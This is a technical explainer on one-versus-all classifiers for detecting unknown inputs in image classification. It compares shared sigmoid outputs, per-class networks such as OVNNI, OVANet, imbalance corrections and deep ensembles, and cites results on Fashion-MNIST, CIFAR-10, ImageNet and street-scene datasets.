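On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with c = 0.1, the average penalty per image was 0.078 for softmax and 0.038 for the K binary classifiers with the hinge loss. Softmax rejected only about 0.01% of the images, although it mislabelled nearly 8%, whereas the binary classifiers rejected 26%. So few rejections at a confidence threshold of 0.9 suggest that the softmax probabilities were adjusted incorrectly, which would exaggerate the difference. A cross-entropy network with an extra output for rejection also had an average penalty of 0.038, so the improvement did not require separate binary classifiers. Because all the test images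 came from known classes, the experiment measured only the rejection of images that the system would probably mislabel.

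## How is the method built on one shared network?

The one-versus-all classifier that needs the least computation is an ordinary network with K sigmoids in place of the softmax, trained to minimise the sum of the K binary losses. Shah built one from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Each of its five outputs has 512 weights and one offset, so the output layer has 2,565 parameters, the same number as with softmax, out of about 11 million in the whole network.

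Running the network also takes nearly the same time and memory with sigmoids as with softmax. Padhy and colleagues point out that one network can learn all K yes-or-no tasks together, with no extra computation in training or use. Li and Shelhamer timed a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes that also updated itself on each batch of test images. A batch took about 175 milliseconds with either softmax or sigmoids, and the sigmoids raised peak memory by about 100 MB, less than 2%.

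The drawback is that all K classifiers use the same features. If the network maps a flower to the same features as a scab leaf, every logit w_k · f(x) + b_k is the same for both images, so both get the same five scores. The other four classifiers therefore provide no independent check on the scab classifier.

Training also does little to prevent such collisions. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is Σ (q_k − t_k) w_k, a weighted sum of the K class vectors. With five classes and 512 features, the loss pushes each image's features in at most five independent directions, all useful for telling the known classes apart. The network keeps a detail that distinguishes flowers from leaves only if that detail helps one of the five classifiers or remains from pre-training.

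The shared features may retain enough detail for a better output layer to use, as they did in an experiment by Shah. Shah scored images by their distance to the five nearest training images in the softmax network's features, and this separated leaves from flowers with an AUROC of 0.81.

### A small network for each class

With a single layer of sigmoids, each class has a flat boundary in feature space. Jang and Kim (2020) replace that layer with one-vs-rest networks. Each class gets its own small hidden layer of ReLU units followed by one sigmoid, and all the classes share the layers that compute the features. They explain that a flat boundary is enough to separate the known classes but leaves a large accepted region with no training examples, and that a hidden layer can bend the boundary to exclude some of that region.

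Suppose u is an input's position along one direction in feature space, measured from the middle of the scab class. Two hidden units can compute max(0, u) and max(0, −u). If the output subtracts both from 3, the logit is 3 − |u|, and the classifier accepts only inputs with u between −3 and 3. A single linear layer would accept every input on one side of a threshold.

This does not guarantee a closed region, because the loss does not require one and a hidden layer with eight units responds to at most eight directions. With 512 features, an input can move without limit in any of the remaining 504 directions and keep the same logit.

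Jang and Kim compared seven versions of their system to separate the effect of the extra layers from that of the decision rule. A class's collective decision score is its logit minus the average logit of the other classes.

| Version | Output layers | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-SoftMax | one linear layer | softmax probability | 0.5 |
| CNN-Sigmoid | one linear layer | sigmoid output | 0.5 |
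| CNN-OVRN | hidden layer per class | sigmoid output | 0.5 |
| Sigmoid-GF (DOC) | one linear layer | sigmoid output | bell curve fitted to each class |
| OVRN-GF | hidden layer per class | sigmoid output | bell curve fitted to each class |
| Sigmoid-CD | one linear layer | collective decision | passes 95% of each class's training images |
| OVRN-CD | hidden layer per class | collective decision | passes 95% of each class's training images |

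In one test, the known classes were the ten MNIST digits and the unknowns were 2 to 47 classes of handwritten letters. In the other, the known classes were the four non-animal classes in CIFAR-10 and the unknowns were 5 to 100 classes from CIFAR-100. OVRN-CD had the highest macro-F1 except when there were very few unknown classes.

The extra layers did not help on their own. With ordinary outputs and a threshold of 0.5, the plain sigmoid layer beat the one-vs-rest networks. Adding the collective decision rule to the one-vs-rest networks raised their macro-F1 by 0.336 when all 100 CIFAR-100 classes were unknown.

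Jang and Kim warned in 2020 that networks with sigmoid outputs tend to overfit their training examples and need calibration. Extra layers make overfitting easier, which could make a fixed threshold of 0.5 too lenient. The collective score may also help more when each class has its own hidden layer. After idealised training with one linear layer, the average logit is the same for every input, so subtracting the other classes' logits does not change the ranking. Separate hidden layers remove that constraint. The ablation does not show which explanation is right, because no version combined the 95% thresholds with ordinary sigmoid outputs.

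The hidden layers can be very small. Jang and Kim used 64 or 128 units per class, but found that performance improved little beyond eight and that adding more hidden layers made no significant difference. Layer size matters when there are many classes. With 512 features and 1,000 classes, 128 units per class would require about 66 million parameters, roughly six times as many as a ResNet-18. Eight units would require 4.1 million, and a plain sigmoid layer 0.5 million. In *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning*, Jang and Kim reused this design and added an output that learns from artificial unknown images.

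### Many noes for every yes

With 1,000 equally common classes, each classifier has 999 negative examples for every positive one, so it could be 99.9% accurate by always predicting negative. Cheng and colleagues list this imbalance among the main difficulties of OVA training.

An obvious remedy is to multiply the loss for every yes by some weight a. If a fraction p of the images with certain features belong to the class, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

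q = a·p / (a·p + 1 − p)

With a = 1, this is p. With a = K − 1, yeses and noes have equal total weight, and an image whose features carry no information about its class gets 0.5 instead of 1/K. The method is useful against unknown inputs because its classifiers answer no by default, and full reweighting removes that default. By contrast, when the penalty for rejection is low, the cost-sensitive loss of Charoenphakdee and colleagues gives a wrong yes more weight than a wrong no, so the classifiers accept fewer inputs.

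The known classes are also imbalanced. Shah's training set has 2.2 negative examples for every positive on scab, but 12.2 on powdery mildew. Shah corrected for this by sampling images in inverse proportion to the frequency of their class. Each class then supplies about a fifth of the draws, so every classifier sees four negatives per positive and still defaults to no.

*Learning Imbalanced Data with Vision Transformers* (2022) changes the logits instead of the sampling. During training, it adds a constant to the logit of each class, where π_k is the class's share of the training images:

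log π_k − log(1 − π_k) + log(K − 1)

The constant is zero for a class with a share of 1/K. For Shah's data it would be 0.58 for scab and −1.12 for powdery mildew. The network compensates for the constants during training, so without them at test time its logits are lower for common classes and higher for rare ones.

If the output layer has trainable offsets with no weight decay on them, the offsets can absorb these constants completely. The trained classifier is then essentially the ordinary one with a different threshold for each class. The correction helps the system find rare diseases, but it can also make the system accept more unknown images as those diseases. For example, a flower that would have had an output of 0.30 for powdery mildew now has 0.57, which is above a threshold of 0.5.

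### The first steps of training

Networks usually start with offsets of zero, so every sigmoid output is close to 0.5. This is a poor start with many classes, because almost all of the correct answers are no. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) starts each offset at −log((1 − π)/π) with π = 1/K, which simplifies to −log(K − 1), or about −6.9 for 1,000 classes. The table shows the loss for one training image, assuming that the features do not yet affect the logits.

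| K = 1,000 | Offsets of 0 | Offsets of −log(999) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of every class | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Loss from the true class | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Loss from the other 999 classes | 692.5 | 1.0 |
| Total loss | 693.1 | 7.9 |
| Upward push on the true class's logit | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Total downward push on the other logits | 499.5 | 0.999 |

A softmax classifier would start at a loss of log(1,000), or 6.9. With offsets of zero, the early gradients mostly teach the network that every class is rare, which disturbs the shared layers. The lower offsets balance the upward and downward pushes from the start. The method also removes weight decay from the offsets, since decay would pull them back towards zero.

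The same adjustment helps in vision-language models. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) trains a model to match images with captions by classifying every image-caption pair in a batch as matching or not. In a batch of about 8,000 images, each image has one correct caption and about 8,000 wrong ones, so the equivalent starting offset is about −9.

The researchers started the offset at −10. After training on 900 million examples, the model classified ImageNet photographs with 63.0% accuracy without training on ImageNet's labels, compared with 61.7% for a starting offset of 0. When the similarity scores also started on a smaller scale, the difference was much larger (61.0% against 53.7%). These tests measured accuracy on a fixed list of classes, so they are evidence that the offset helps training, but they don't test whether it helps the model reject images from unknown classes.

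Saturation is probably a smaller problem than Cheng and colleagues suggest. They write that sigmoids saturate more easily than softmax, so the gradient vanishes when a logit is extremely high or low. The sigmoid's own slope does vanish there, but it cancels out of the gradient of the binary cross-entropy, which is q_k − t_k. For a scab leaf with a scab logit of −10, the gradient is still almost −1. If the code computes the loss from the logit instead of from a rounded probability, the gradient vanishes only where the answer is already right.

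### Keeping accuracy with many classes

Cheng and colleagues also expect OVA training to choose the right known class less reliably as K grows, because no binary loss compares two classes directly. The evidence for this is mixed. Padhy and colleagues found that ordinary linear logits with sigmoids were about as accurate as softmax on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With a small language model that sorted requests into 150 types, OVA was slightly more accurate than softmax (90.7% against 90.2%).

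Distance-based logits were less accurate than softmax on ImageNet. Padhy and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the small number of images per class in each batch, about four in their batches of 4,096. But Cheng and colleagues trained distance-based logits on CIFAR-100 with batches of 64, fewer than one image per class, and doubling the batch size reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Having few images per class therefore does not seem enough to explain the lower accuracy on ImageNet.

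The form of the logit may matter more. Cheng and colleagues use

z_k = −ξ (‖f(x) − μ_k‖² − τ_k)

where μ_k is the class centre, ξ is a fixed scale and τ_k is a threshold that training can adjust. The class accepts inputs whose squared distance from the centre is below τ_k. In Padhy and colleagues' version, the output always falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 1.1, so the features have to adapt to a fixed radius. Cheng and colleagues also add a separate loss that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class.

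Their main remedy for lost accuracy is a hybrid loss:

L = β · L_OVA + (1 − β) · L_multi

The binary outputs can be combined into K + 1 probabilities, and L_multi is the cross-entropy of these. β is 0.95 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.8 on ImageNet subsets, so the binary losses have most of the weight.

Suppose a scab leaf has logits (3, 2.5, −2). The scab output is already 0.95, so the OVA loss raises the scab logit with a gradient of only −0.047, even though the rust logit is nearly as high. The multiclass loss compares the logits with each other and so gives scab a probability of just 0.60. The hybrid loss combines the two, and with β at 0.8 its gradient on the scab logit is −0.118, two and a half times as strong as under the OVA loss alone. Its gradient on the rust logit is slightly weaker, at 0.81 instead of 0.92. On 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50, the hybrid loss raised accuracy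 from 79.3% to 79.7%, compared with 79.4% for an ordinary softmax classifier.

Cheng and colleagues froze a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained only the centres and thresholds. They found the starting values were essential. Each centre starts at the average of its class's features, and each threshold at twice the average squared distance from that centre. A typical training image is then inside its own class's region from the first step, and training no longer has to find the centres from a few images at a time.

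### Training only the hardest negative

To handle the large number of negatives, Saito and Saenko's *OVANet* ignores most of them during training. In their example, the classes are cat, dog and turtle. The useful boundary for cats separates them from dogs, since turtles are easy to tell apart from both. If easy negatives dominate training, the boundary can end up halfway between cats and turtles and accept too many unknown animals as cats.

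Easy negatives can still do harm when there are many of them, even if the classifier's output on each is low. Suppose the cat classifier outputs 0.5 on images of dogs and 0.01 on images of each of 198 easy classes. If all the classes are equally common, the easy images push the cat logit down with a total gradient of 1.98, about four times the gradient from the dog images.

For each training image, OVANet updates the classifier of the true class and the one wrong classifier with the highest yes probability:

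L = −log q_y + max [−log(1 − q_k)], with the maximum over every class k other than y.

Each image now serves as a positive example for one classifier and a negative example for another, however many classes there are. But these classifiers never learn to choose among all the known classes, so OVANet also needs an ordinary softmax classifier on the same features. At test time, the softmax classifier picks the most likely class, and only that class's yes-or-no classifier decides whether to reject the input. The chance of a false positive therefore does not accumulate over K classifiers. Saito and Saenko report that performance dropped considerably when they trained without the softmax classifier.

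OVANet is designed for a network that learns from labelled images of one kind and then has to work on unlabelled images of another. In one test, the labelled images were photographs of 200 classes, and the unlabelled images were paintings that included 145 unknown classes. The system rejected 74.4% of the unknown paintings with the hardest-negative rule and only 11.3% without it. In a test on office objects with just ten known classes, the rule made much less difference, raising the rejection rate from 82.7% to 90.3%.

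AUROC on the paintings hardly changed, at 0.676 with the rule and 0.661 without it. The rule did little to improve the ranking of known and unknown images, and mostly moved the boundary to a place where a fixed threshold works. That is still useful because a deployed system has no labelled unknowns for choosing a better threshold. *MLNet* (2023), a later method for the same problem, keeps OVANet's architecture and its hardest-negative training.

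Having more known classes can help the system reject unknowns. When Saito and Saenko added known classes and kept the unknown ones fixed, the share of unknowns that the system rejected rose or stayed the same. They attribute this to the additional hard negatives.

### Updating a network on unlabelled images

OVANet also trains on the unlabelled images by making each classifier's yes-or-no output more certain. This can move an unknown image towards a clear "no" for every class, whereas the same step with softmax would have to push it towards some known class.

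Li and Shelhamer tested this difference in 2026 with Tent, a method that adjusts a network's normalisation layers during use to make its predictions more confident. They ran their CIFAR-10 network on heavily corrupted images, once with softmax and once with the retrained sigmoid layer. Half of the images in each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half showed house numbers.

| Output function | Accuracy before Tent | Accuracy after Tent | AUROC before Tent | AUROC after Tent |
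|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.7% | 85.3% | 0.779 | 0.700 |
| Sigmoids | 81.5% | 85.1% | 0.806 | 0.830 |

Accuracy improved by the same amount with both functions, but the updates made softmax worse at detecting unknown images and made sigmoids better at it. UniEnt, which tries to identify the unknown images and makes the network less confident about them, did better still, with an AUROC of 0.872.

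The results were weaker with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. On corrupted photographs, accuracy before any updates was 18.2% with softmax and 15.1% with sigmoids. When half of each batch was unknown, Tent reduced these figures to 5.6% and 7.0% respectively, while UniEnt reached 35.5%. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, Tent with sigmoids raised AUROC from 0.514 to 0.566 but lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 33.3%. Retraining only the last layer may partly explain the lost accuracy, since Padhy and colleagues trained the whole network with sigmoids and matched softmax on ImageNet.

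## What does training a separate network for each class add?

When K classifiers share one network, an unknown image that produces the same features as a scab leaf also gets the same K outputs. Separate networks learn their own features, so a match in one network determines only that network's output. Franchi and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2020 and named it OVNNI, after the title of their paper.

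### Multiplying two scores

OVNNI consists of K + 1 complete networks:

1. For each class k, a binary network learns to answer yes for that class and no for all the others. Its output is q_k. The training loss gives the rarer yes examples more weight.
2. One further network learns to choose among all K classes with softmax. Its output for class k is p_k.
3. The score for class k is the product r_k = q_k × p_k.
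4. The largest product is the system's confidence, and its class is the label.

Suppose the softmax network gives an image a probability of 0.976 for scab, but the scab network gives it only 0.12. OVNNI multiplies the two, for a score of about 0.12. If the scab network had given 0.95, the score would have been 0.93. A product of two probabilities is never larger than either of them, so OVNNI gives a class a high score only when both networks give it a high probability.

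The products sum to at most one. Each q_k is at most 1, so each r_k is at most p_k, and the p_k sum to one. The shortfall is

1 − Σ q_k p_k = Σ p_k (1 − q_k)

The shortfall is the probability that a binary network would reject its class if the class were picked at random according to the softmax probabilities. It is about 0.88 for the image with a softmax probability of 0.976 and a binary network output of 0.12. Franchi and colleagues illustrate the shortfall with networks trained only on the digits 0, 1 and 2. Softmax outputs for three classes always lie on a triangle because they sum to one. OVNNI's outputs can sum to less than one and so leave the triangle, and those for the other seven digits lay far from its corners.

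The shortfall measures doubt of any kind, so it isn't the probability that the input is unknown. If a leaf is equally likely to have scab or rust, and the softmax and binary outputs for each disease are all 0.5, both products are 0.25 and the shortfall is 0.5, even though the leaf certainly belongs to a known class. The largest product counts the ambiguity twice, because ambiguity lowers both the softmax probability and the binary output. The leaf therefore scores 0.25, slightly below the 0.27 of an unknown image with a softmax probability of 0.9 and a binary output of 0.3.

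### Why a softmax network is still needed

Gepperth (2016), in *A pragmatic approach to multi-class classification*, notes that every method that splits a multiclass problem into binary ones has to make the outputs of different classifiers comparable. Training the networks separately does nothing to ensure this. A scab leaf might get 0.97 from the scab network and 0.99 from the rust network, and the plain rule of picking the highest score would label it rust. The softmax network learns to compare the classes. If it gives scab 0.90 and rust 0.08, multiplying the two networks' scores by these values gives 0.87 for scab and 0.08 for rust, and the leaf is correctly labeled scab.

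Franchi and colleagues give a related reason, treating the softmax score as an estimate of how reliable each binary classifier is near the input, an idea they take from earlier work on support vector machines. In most of their results, the softmax network is the more accurate of the two components, although they write that it is the less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the binary networks alone had an accuracy of 89.3%, the softmax network 93.1% and OVNNI 93.3%.

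The softmax network also stops false acceptances from adding up over the K classifiers, because a false acceptance matters only if it comes from the classifier for the class the softmax network chose. If the softmax network is confident about 30% of unknown images, and the binary network for the chosen class accepts 20% of those, 6% of unknown images get through. The 20% could be much higher in practice, because if one network classifies an image as scab, another often will too.

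Far from the training data, the softmax probability of one class almost always tends to one, so OVNNI's confidence tends to the output of that class's binary network. If each binary output is equally likely to tend to zero or one, as Wójcik and colleagues assume, OVNNI becomes fully confident in half of all directions, while plain OVA with ten classes does so in 99.9% of them.

### Weights that can wear off

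Franchi and colleagues base the weight of a class on 1 − τ, where τ is its share of the training images. If this is applied to both sides of a binary task with ten equally common classes, each yes example weighs nine times as much as a no example. As on a shared network, full reweighting removes the default of no. A network that fits the weighted loss exactly outputs 0.9 instead of 0.5 for an image with an even chance of belonging to its class. The ambiguous leaf's largest product would be 0.45 instead of 0.25, so the weights undo most of the double counting but also make the binary networks more likely to accept an image.

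It is unclear how much of this effect remains after training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with up to 256 times as much weight on one class as on the other. The weights mattered early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data they had no clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs, whether the images came from the two known classes or from eight others. A network that can fit every training image doesn't have to trade errors on one class against errors on another, so the weights have little effect.

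In their tests, weighting regained some of its effect when the network used weight decay or batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. The ResNet-50 that Franchi and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 includes batch normalisation, so the weighting may have kept some influence there. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that weighting made no difference to deep networks on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, even with weight decay. For rejecting unknown inputs, it may be better if the effect of weighting fades during training.

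### Results on digits, photographs and street scenes

Franchi and colleagues ran two tests on whole images and three on street scenes, in which the network labels every pixel:

- On MNIST, the ten digits were the known classes and images of letters were the unknowns. The networks had three fully connected layers.
- On CIFAR-10, the unknowns were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.
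- On CamVid, they removed the labels for cars, pedestrians and bicycles from the training images and used those three classes as unknowns.
- StreetHazards has 5,125 synthetic training scenes with 13 classes, and its 1,500 test scenes contain objects from 250 further classes.
- BDD Anomaly has 6,688 real training scenes with 17 classes, and its 361 test scenes add two more, motorcycles and trains.

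They compared OVNNI with other methods, including a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several softmax networks trained from different random starts. All the ensemble methods used the same number of networks. The table gives the AUROC.

| Test | Softmax | Deep ensemble | Binary networks alone | OVNNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.940 | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.885 | 0.922 |
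| CamVid | 0.754 | 0.797 | 0.971 | 0.961 |
| StreetHazards | 0.887 | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.912 |
| BDD Anomaly | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.872 |

OVNNI beat the single softmax network on every dataset and the deep ensemble on all but CIFAR-10, though its lead over the ensemble was tiny on BDD Anomaly. Multiplying the binary networks' scores by the softmax score helped most on CIFAR-10. On CamVid and StreetHazards it slightly lowered the AUROC, so OVNNI's ability to detect unknowns there came entirely from the binary networks.

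The CamVid gain of about 0.2 is much larger than the others and may have a special cause. Cars, pedestrians and bicycles were still visible in the training images, as unlabelled pixels. If the binary training counted those pixels among "all the other classes", the networks learned to reject the objects that later served as unknowns. Franchi and colleagues don't say how they treated these pixels in the binary tasks. The labelling results on CamVid are also surprising, because the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 52.9% for the softmax network and 52.8% for the binary networks, but 66.1% for the product of their outputs.

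Unknown pixels are rare in street scenes, so AUROC can be high even when most flagged pixels are false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve reflects these false alarms, because precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unknown. On BDD Anomaly, this area was only 0.067 for OVNNI, 0.054 for softmax and 0.049 for the binary networks alone. At such values, most flagged pixels belong to known classes. On StreetHazards, OVNNI nearly doubled the area, from 0.069 to 0.126, but it was still low.

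### Two versions of the calibration result

Franchi and colleagues emphasise calibration, and they argue that OVNNI's better calibration on CIFAR-10 outweighs the deep ensemble's better detection. In their preprint, they report expected calibration errors of 0.606 for softmax, 0.422 for the deep ensemble and 0.187 for OVNNI. The softmax figure is far too high for an overconfident classifier that labels 93.1% of known images correctly, because its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.069.

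The number makes sense if the calculation also included the house numbers and counted them all as misclassified. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and SVHN about 26,000, so the accuracy on the pooled images would be about 26%. An average confidence of 0.86 would produce the reported error. On this measure, a system that assigned every image a confidence of 0.26 would be almost perfectly calibrated, although its confidence couldn't distinguish known from unknown images.

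In a later workshop poster, Franchi and colleagues added a second column for CIFAR-10, headed "Real ECE", which changes the ranking:

| Method | ECE in the preprint | "Real ECE" on the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.606 | 0.028 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.422 | 0.012 |
| Binary networks alone | 0.468 | 0.080 |
| OVNNI | 0.187 | 0.019 |

The deep ensemble is now the best calibrated, and the binary networks alone are calibrated worse than softmax. The new values are small enough that they could be calibration errors on known images only. OVNNI still improves on a single softmax network, but the claim that it has the best calibration on CIFAR-10 holds only for the first column.

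### What separate features can and cannot do

Training a separate network for each class may help because the five networks discard different information, so the other four may reject an image that the scab network accepts as scab. The features of each network are not necessarily richer, however. Its loss pushes an image's features in only one direction, compared with up to five for a network with five shared sigmoid outputs. The scab network can therefore discard everything that does not help separate scab from the other leaves.

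Franchi and colleagues projected the features of digits and letters onto two dimensions. The letters lay in the middle, mixed with the digits, in the softmax network, but closer to the edge in the binary network of the predicted class. This is weaker evidence than the detection scores, because two-dimensional projections lose most of the structure of the features.

Separate training also does not guarantee independent failures. When Byrd and Lipton trained their cat-and-dog networks from different random starts, on average 78% of them agreed on the label of a cat or dog image, and 71% on the label of an image from the eight unknown classes. But they agreed almost perfectly on random noise, nearly always labeling it "cat". OVNNI's networks have different tasks as well as different starts, which may make their errors more varied, but they all train on the same images.

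Each binary network trains on few positive examples, such as the 644 images of powdery mildew in Shah's training set. A shared network can reuse what it learns about the spots caused by one disease to recognise another, but a separate network is trained with all the other leaves under a single "no" label. This could explain why the binary networks were less accurate than softmax on CIFAR-10, even with 5,000 positive examples each.

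On easier images, the loss in accuracy is small. Hafiz and Hassaballah (2020), in *Digit Image Recognition Using an Ensemble of One-Versus-All Deep Network Classifiers*, trained ten binary networks and one ordinary network on 1,000 images of digits, roughly 100 per digit. The binary networks scored 93.6% and the ordinary one 94.0%, a difference of two images out of 500. With 40,000 training images, the binary networks scored 98.50% and the ordinary one 98.49%, a difference of one image out of 8,000. In that test, the binary networks had an extra layer and a lower learning rate, but the ordinary network did not. None of these tests included unknown inputs.

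Training a separate network for each class can make it easier to add new classes. *OvA-INN* (2020) trains each network to estimate how likely an input is under its class, without using the other classes as negatives, so the existing networks stay unchanged when a class is added. The method reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after learning the 100 classes one at a time. OVNNI would benefit less, because its existing binary networks would never have seen the new class as a negative and its softmax network would need retraining.

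### The cost for 10, 100 and 1,000 classes

A ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million parameters before its output layer, and a shared OVA classifier adds only 513 per class. OVNNI needs K + 1 complete networks. Hafiz and Hassaballah found that each binary network took almost as long to train as the ordinary multiclass one, so total training time grows in proportion to the number of networks. The table assumes four bytes per parameter and one day to train a network on one processor.

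| Known classes | Parameters, shared | Parameters, OVNNI | Storage, OVNNI | Training, shared | Training, OVNNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2 million | 123 million | 0.5 GB | 1 day | 11 days |
| 100 | 11.2 million | 1.1 billion | 4.5 GB | 1 day | 101 days |
| 1,000 | 11.7 million | 11.2 billion | 45 GB | 1 day | 2.7 years |

The networks can be trained in parallel, which saves time but does not reduce the total computation. Jang and Kim's compromise of adding small class-specific layers to shared features takes much less computation.

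Running OVNNI can take far less computation than training it. Since r_k is never larger than p_k, one can run the softmax network first, then run the binary networks in descending order of softmax probability, and stop when the best product so far is at least as large as the next p_k. For the image with 0.976 and 0.12, the first product is 0.12 and no other class's product can exceed 0.024, so the softmax network and one binary network are enough to find the exact label and confidence, however many classes there are. This saves less computation on street scenes, because different pixels of one image need different binary networks.

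In the journal version, *One Versus All for Deep Neural Network for Uncertainty (OVNNI) Quantification* (2022), Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues argue that OVNNI makes up for its extra computation by being easy to use and needing no examples of unknown inputs. This is a fair reason to prefer it to methods that need such examples, but not to K sigmoids on one network, which don't need them either and add almost no computation.

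### Which change produced the gain?

OVNNI differs from a single softmax network in its loss, its features and its number of parameters, and the experiments change all three at once. The number of parameters alone could matter a great deal. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. The two performed almost equally well, and the images on which the ensemble improved on a single ResNet-18 tended to be those on which the wider network did too. The shifted test images still showed known classes, so the result may not hold for unknown ones.

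The deep ensemble in Franchi and colleagues' tests partly controls for size. On CIFAR-10 it raised AUROC by 0.126 over softmax, slightly more than OVNNI's 0.118, so the additional networks could account for the whole gain there. On CamVid it raised AUROC by only 0.043, compared with 0.207 for OVNNI, and size probably doesn't explain most of that difference.

Neither comparison separates the effect of the binary loss from the effect of learning separate features for each class. That would require a ResNet-50 with ten sigmoid outputs on shared features, which the experiments do not include. Multiplying those outputs by the scores of an ordinary softmax network would also test the product rule with two networks instead of eleven. If this version matched OVNNI's 0.922 on CIFAR-10, there would be little reason to train a separate network for each class.

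## Why are one-versus-all classifiers not an ensemble method for uncertainty?

An ensemble method for uncertainty trains several models on the same task and measures how much their predictions differ. A one-versus-all classifier predicts separately whether an input belongs to each of K classes, so it makes only one prediction per task. Its outputs can indicate that an input matches no known class, but not how much retraining the network would change them.

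### How a deep ensemble measures disagreement

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several networks, five by default, on the same images and the same K classes. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their softmax outputs. Averaging also improves accuracy. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five.

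The usual measure of disagreement uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all classes are equally likely. For M networks with outputs p_1 to p_M and average p̄, disagreement is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy:

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

The table works this out for three networks and three classes (scab, rust and powdery mildew), using natural logarithms.

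| Outputs of the three networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) from all three | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) from all three | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same average prediction, but in the second row each network is confident of a different disease, while in the third every network is equally unsure. Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, and the disagreement between networks as epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce.

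This formula always gives a single network zero epistemic uncertainty, because the network is an ensemble with one member (*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, 2024), but that does not mean its prediction is reliable. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) explains that a single probabilistic prediction comes from one hypothesis about the data. Training discards the alternatives, so the prediction cannot represent uncertainty about which hypothesis is right.

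### When all the members are wrong together

An average of softmax outputs still sums to one. If three networks each assign a flower a probability of 0.976 for scab, the ensemble does too, and the disagreement between them is zero. Averaging helps when the networks favour different classes, because the confidence of the average is never higher than the average confidence of the members. But with K classes, that confidence can't fall below 1/K, and no average of softmax outputs can represent "none of these classes".

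Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found this kind of agreement when they trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on images of letters. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that looked less like digits. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement does not explicitly compare an input with the training inputs. Disagreement reveals an unfamiliar input only if the networks happen to respond to it differently.

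Far from the training data, each ReLU network becomes almost certain of some class. If five networks chose among ten classes independently and at random, all five would agree only once in 10,000 cases, so disagreement would nearly always reveal the problem. Real networks are much less independent. For example, nearly all of Byrd and Lipton's networks labelled random noise "cat". *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) argues that ordinary ensembles are often not diverse enough, so scoring inputs by disagreement can make detection worse. It proposes training the networks to disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

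A single OVA network needs no such diversity to reject a flower, since its outputs can all be low. Padhy and colleagues class deep ensembles among the methods that improve model uncertainty, and OVA as a change in how a network turns its features into probabilities. The two methods therefore address different failures, and neither is guaranteed to detect an unknown image whose features match those of scab in every network.

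### Spread across classes

The table shows why the K outputs of an OVA classifier should not be treated as K votes, or their spread as disagreement.

| OVA outputs for scab, rust, mildew | Meaning | Standard deviation across classes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | perfect answer for a scab leaf | 0.47 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | confident answer of scab | 0.40 |
| (0.95, 0.95, 0) | two yeses | 0.45 |
| (0.05, 0.03, 0.02) | rejection | 0.01 |

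The perfect answer has the largest spread that three numbers between 0 and 1 can have. The rejection has almost no spread, because all three classifiers give nearly the same output. If the three outputs are treated as three networks' estimates of the same probability, the entropy formula gives a "disagreement" of 0.40 for the confident answer and 0.002 for the rejection. A system that rejected inputs with high spread would reject clear scab leaves and accept flowers.

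One-versus-all classifiers give different outputs because each estimates the probability of a different class. A scab output of 0.90 and a rust output of 0.05 are consistent, and if an image can have only one label, each makes the other more plausible. But if two networks trained on the same task give scab outputs of 0.90 and 0.05 for the same image, they disagree.

A single OVA network gives only one scab output per image. If that output is 0.05, retraining from another random start might give 0.04 or 0.70, so we can't tell from the first output alone whether the rejection is stable or lucky.

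### Two meanings of "ensemble"

Franchi and colleagues, however, call their K binary networks an ensemble and compare them directly with deep ensembles. They write that diversity in a deep ensemble comes from networks converging to different solutions to the same problem, while in their system it comes from labelling the training images differently for each network. They also say that their method quantifies epistemic uncertainty.

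Researchers have long used the word "ensemble" for a set of binary classifiers, including in work on support vector machines. Charoenphakdee and colleagues describe their method as learning an ensemble of K cost-sensitive classifiers. They add that one network with K outputs can learn all of them, so in this usage a single network can contain an ensemble. Jang and Kim similarly describe a collective decision by several one-vs-rest networks.

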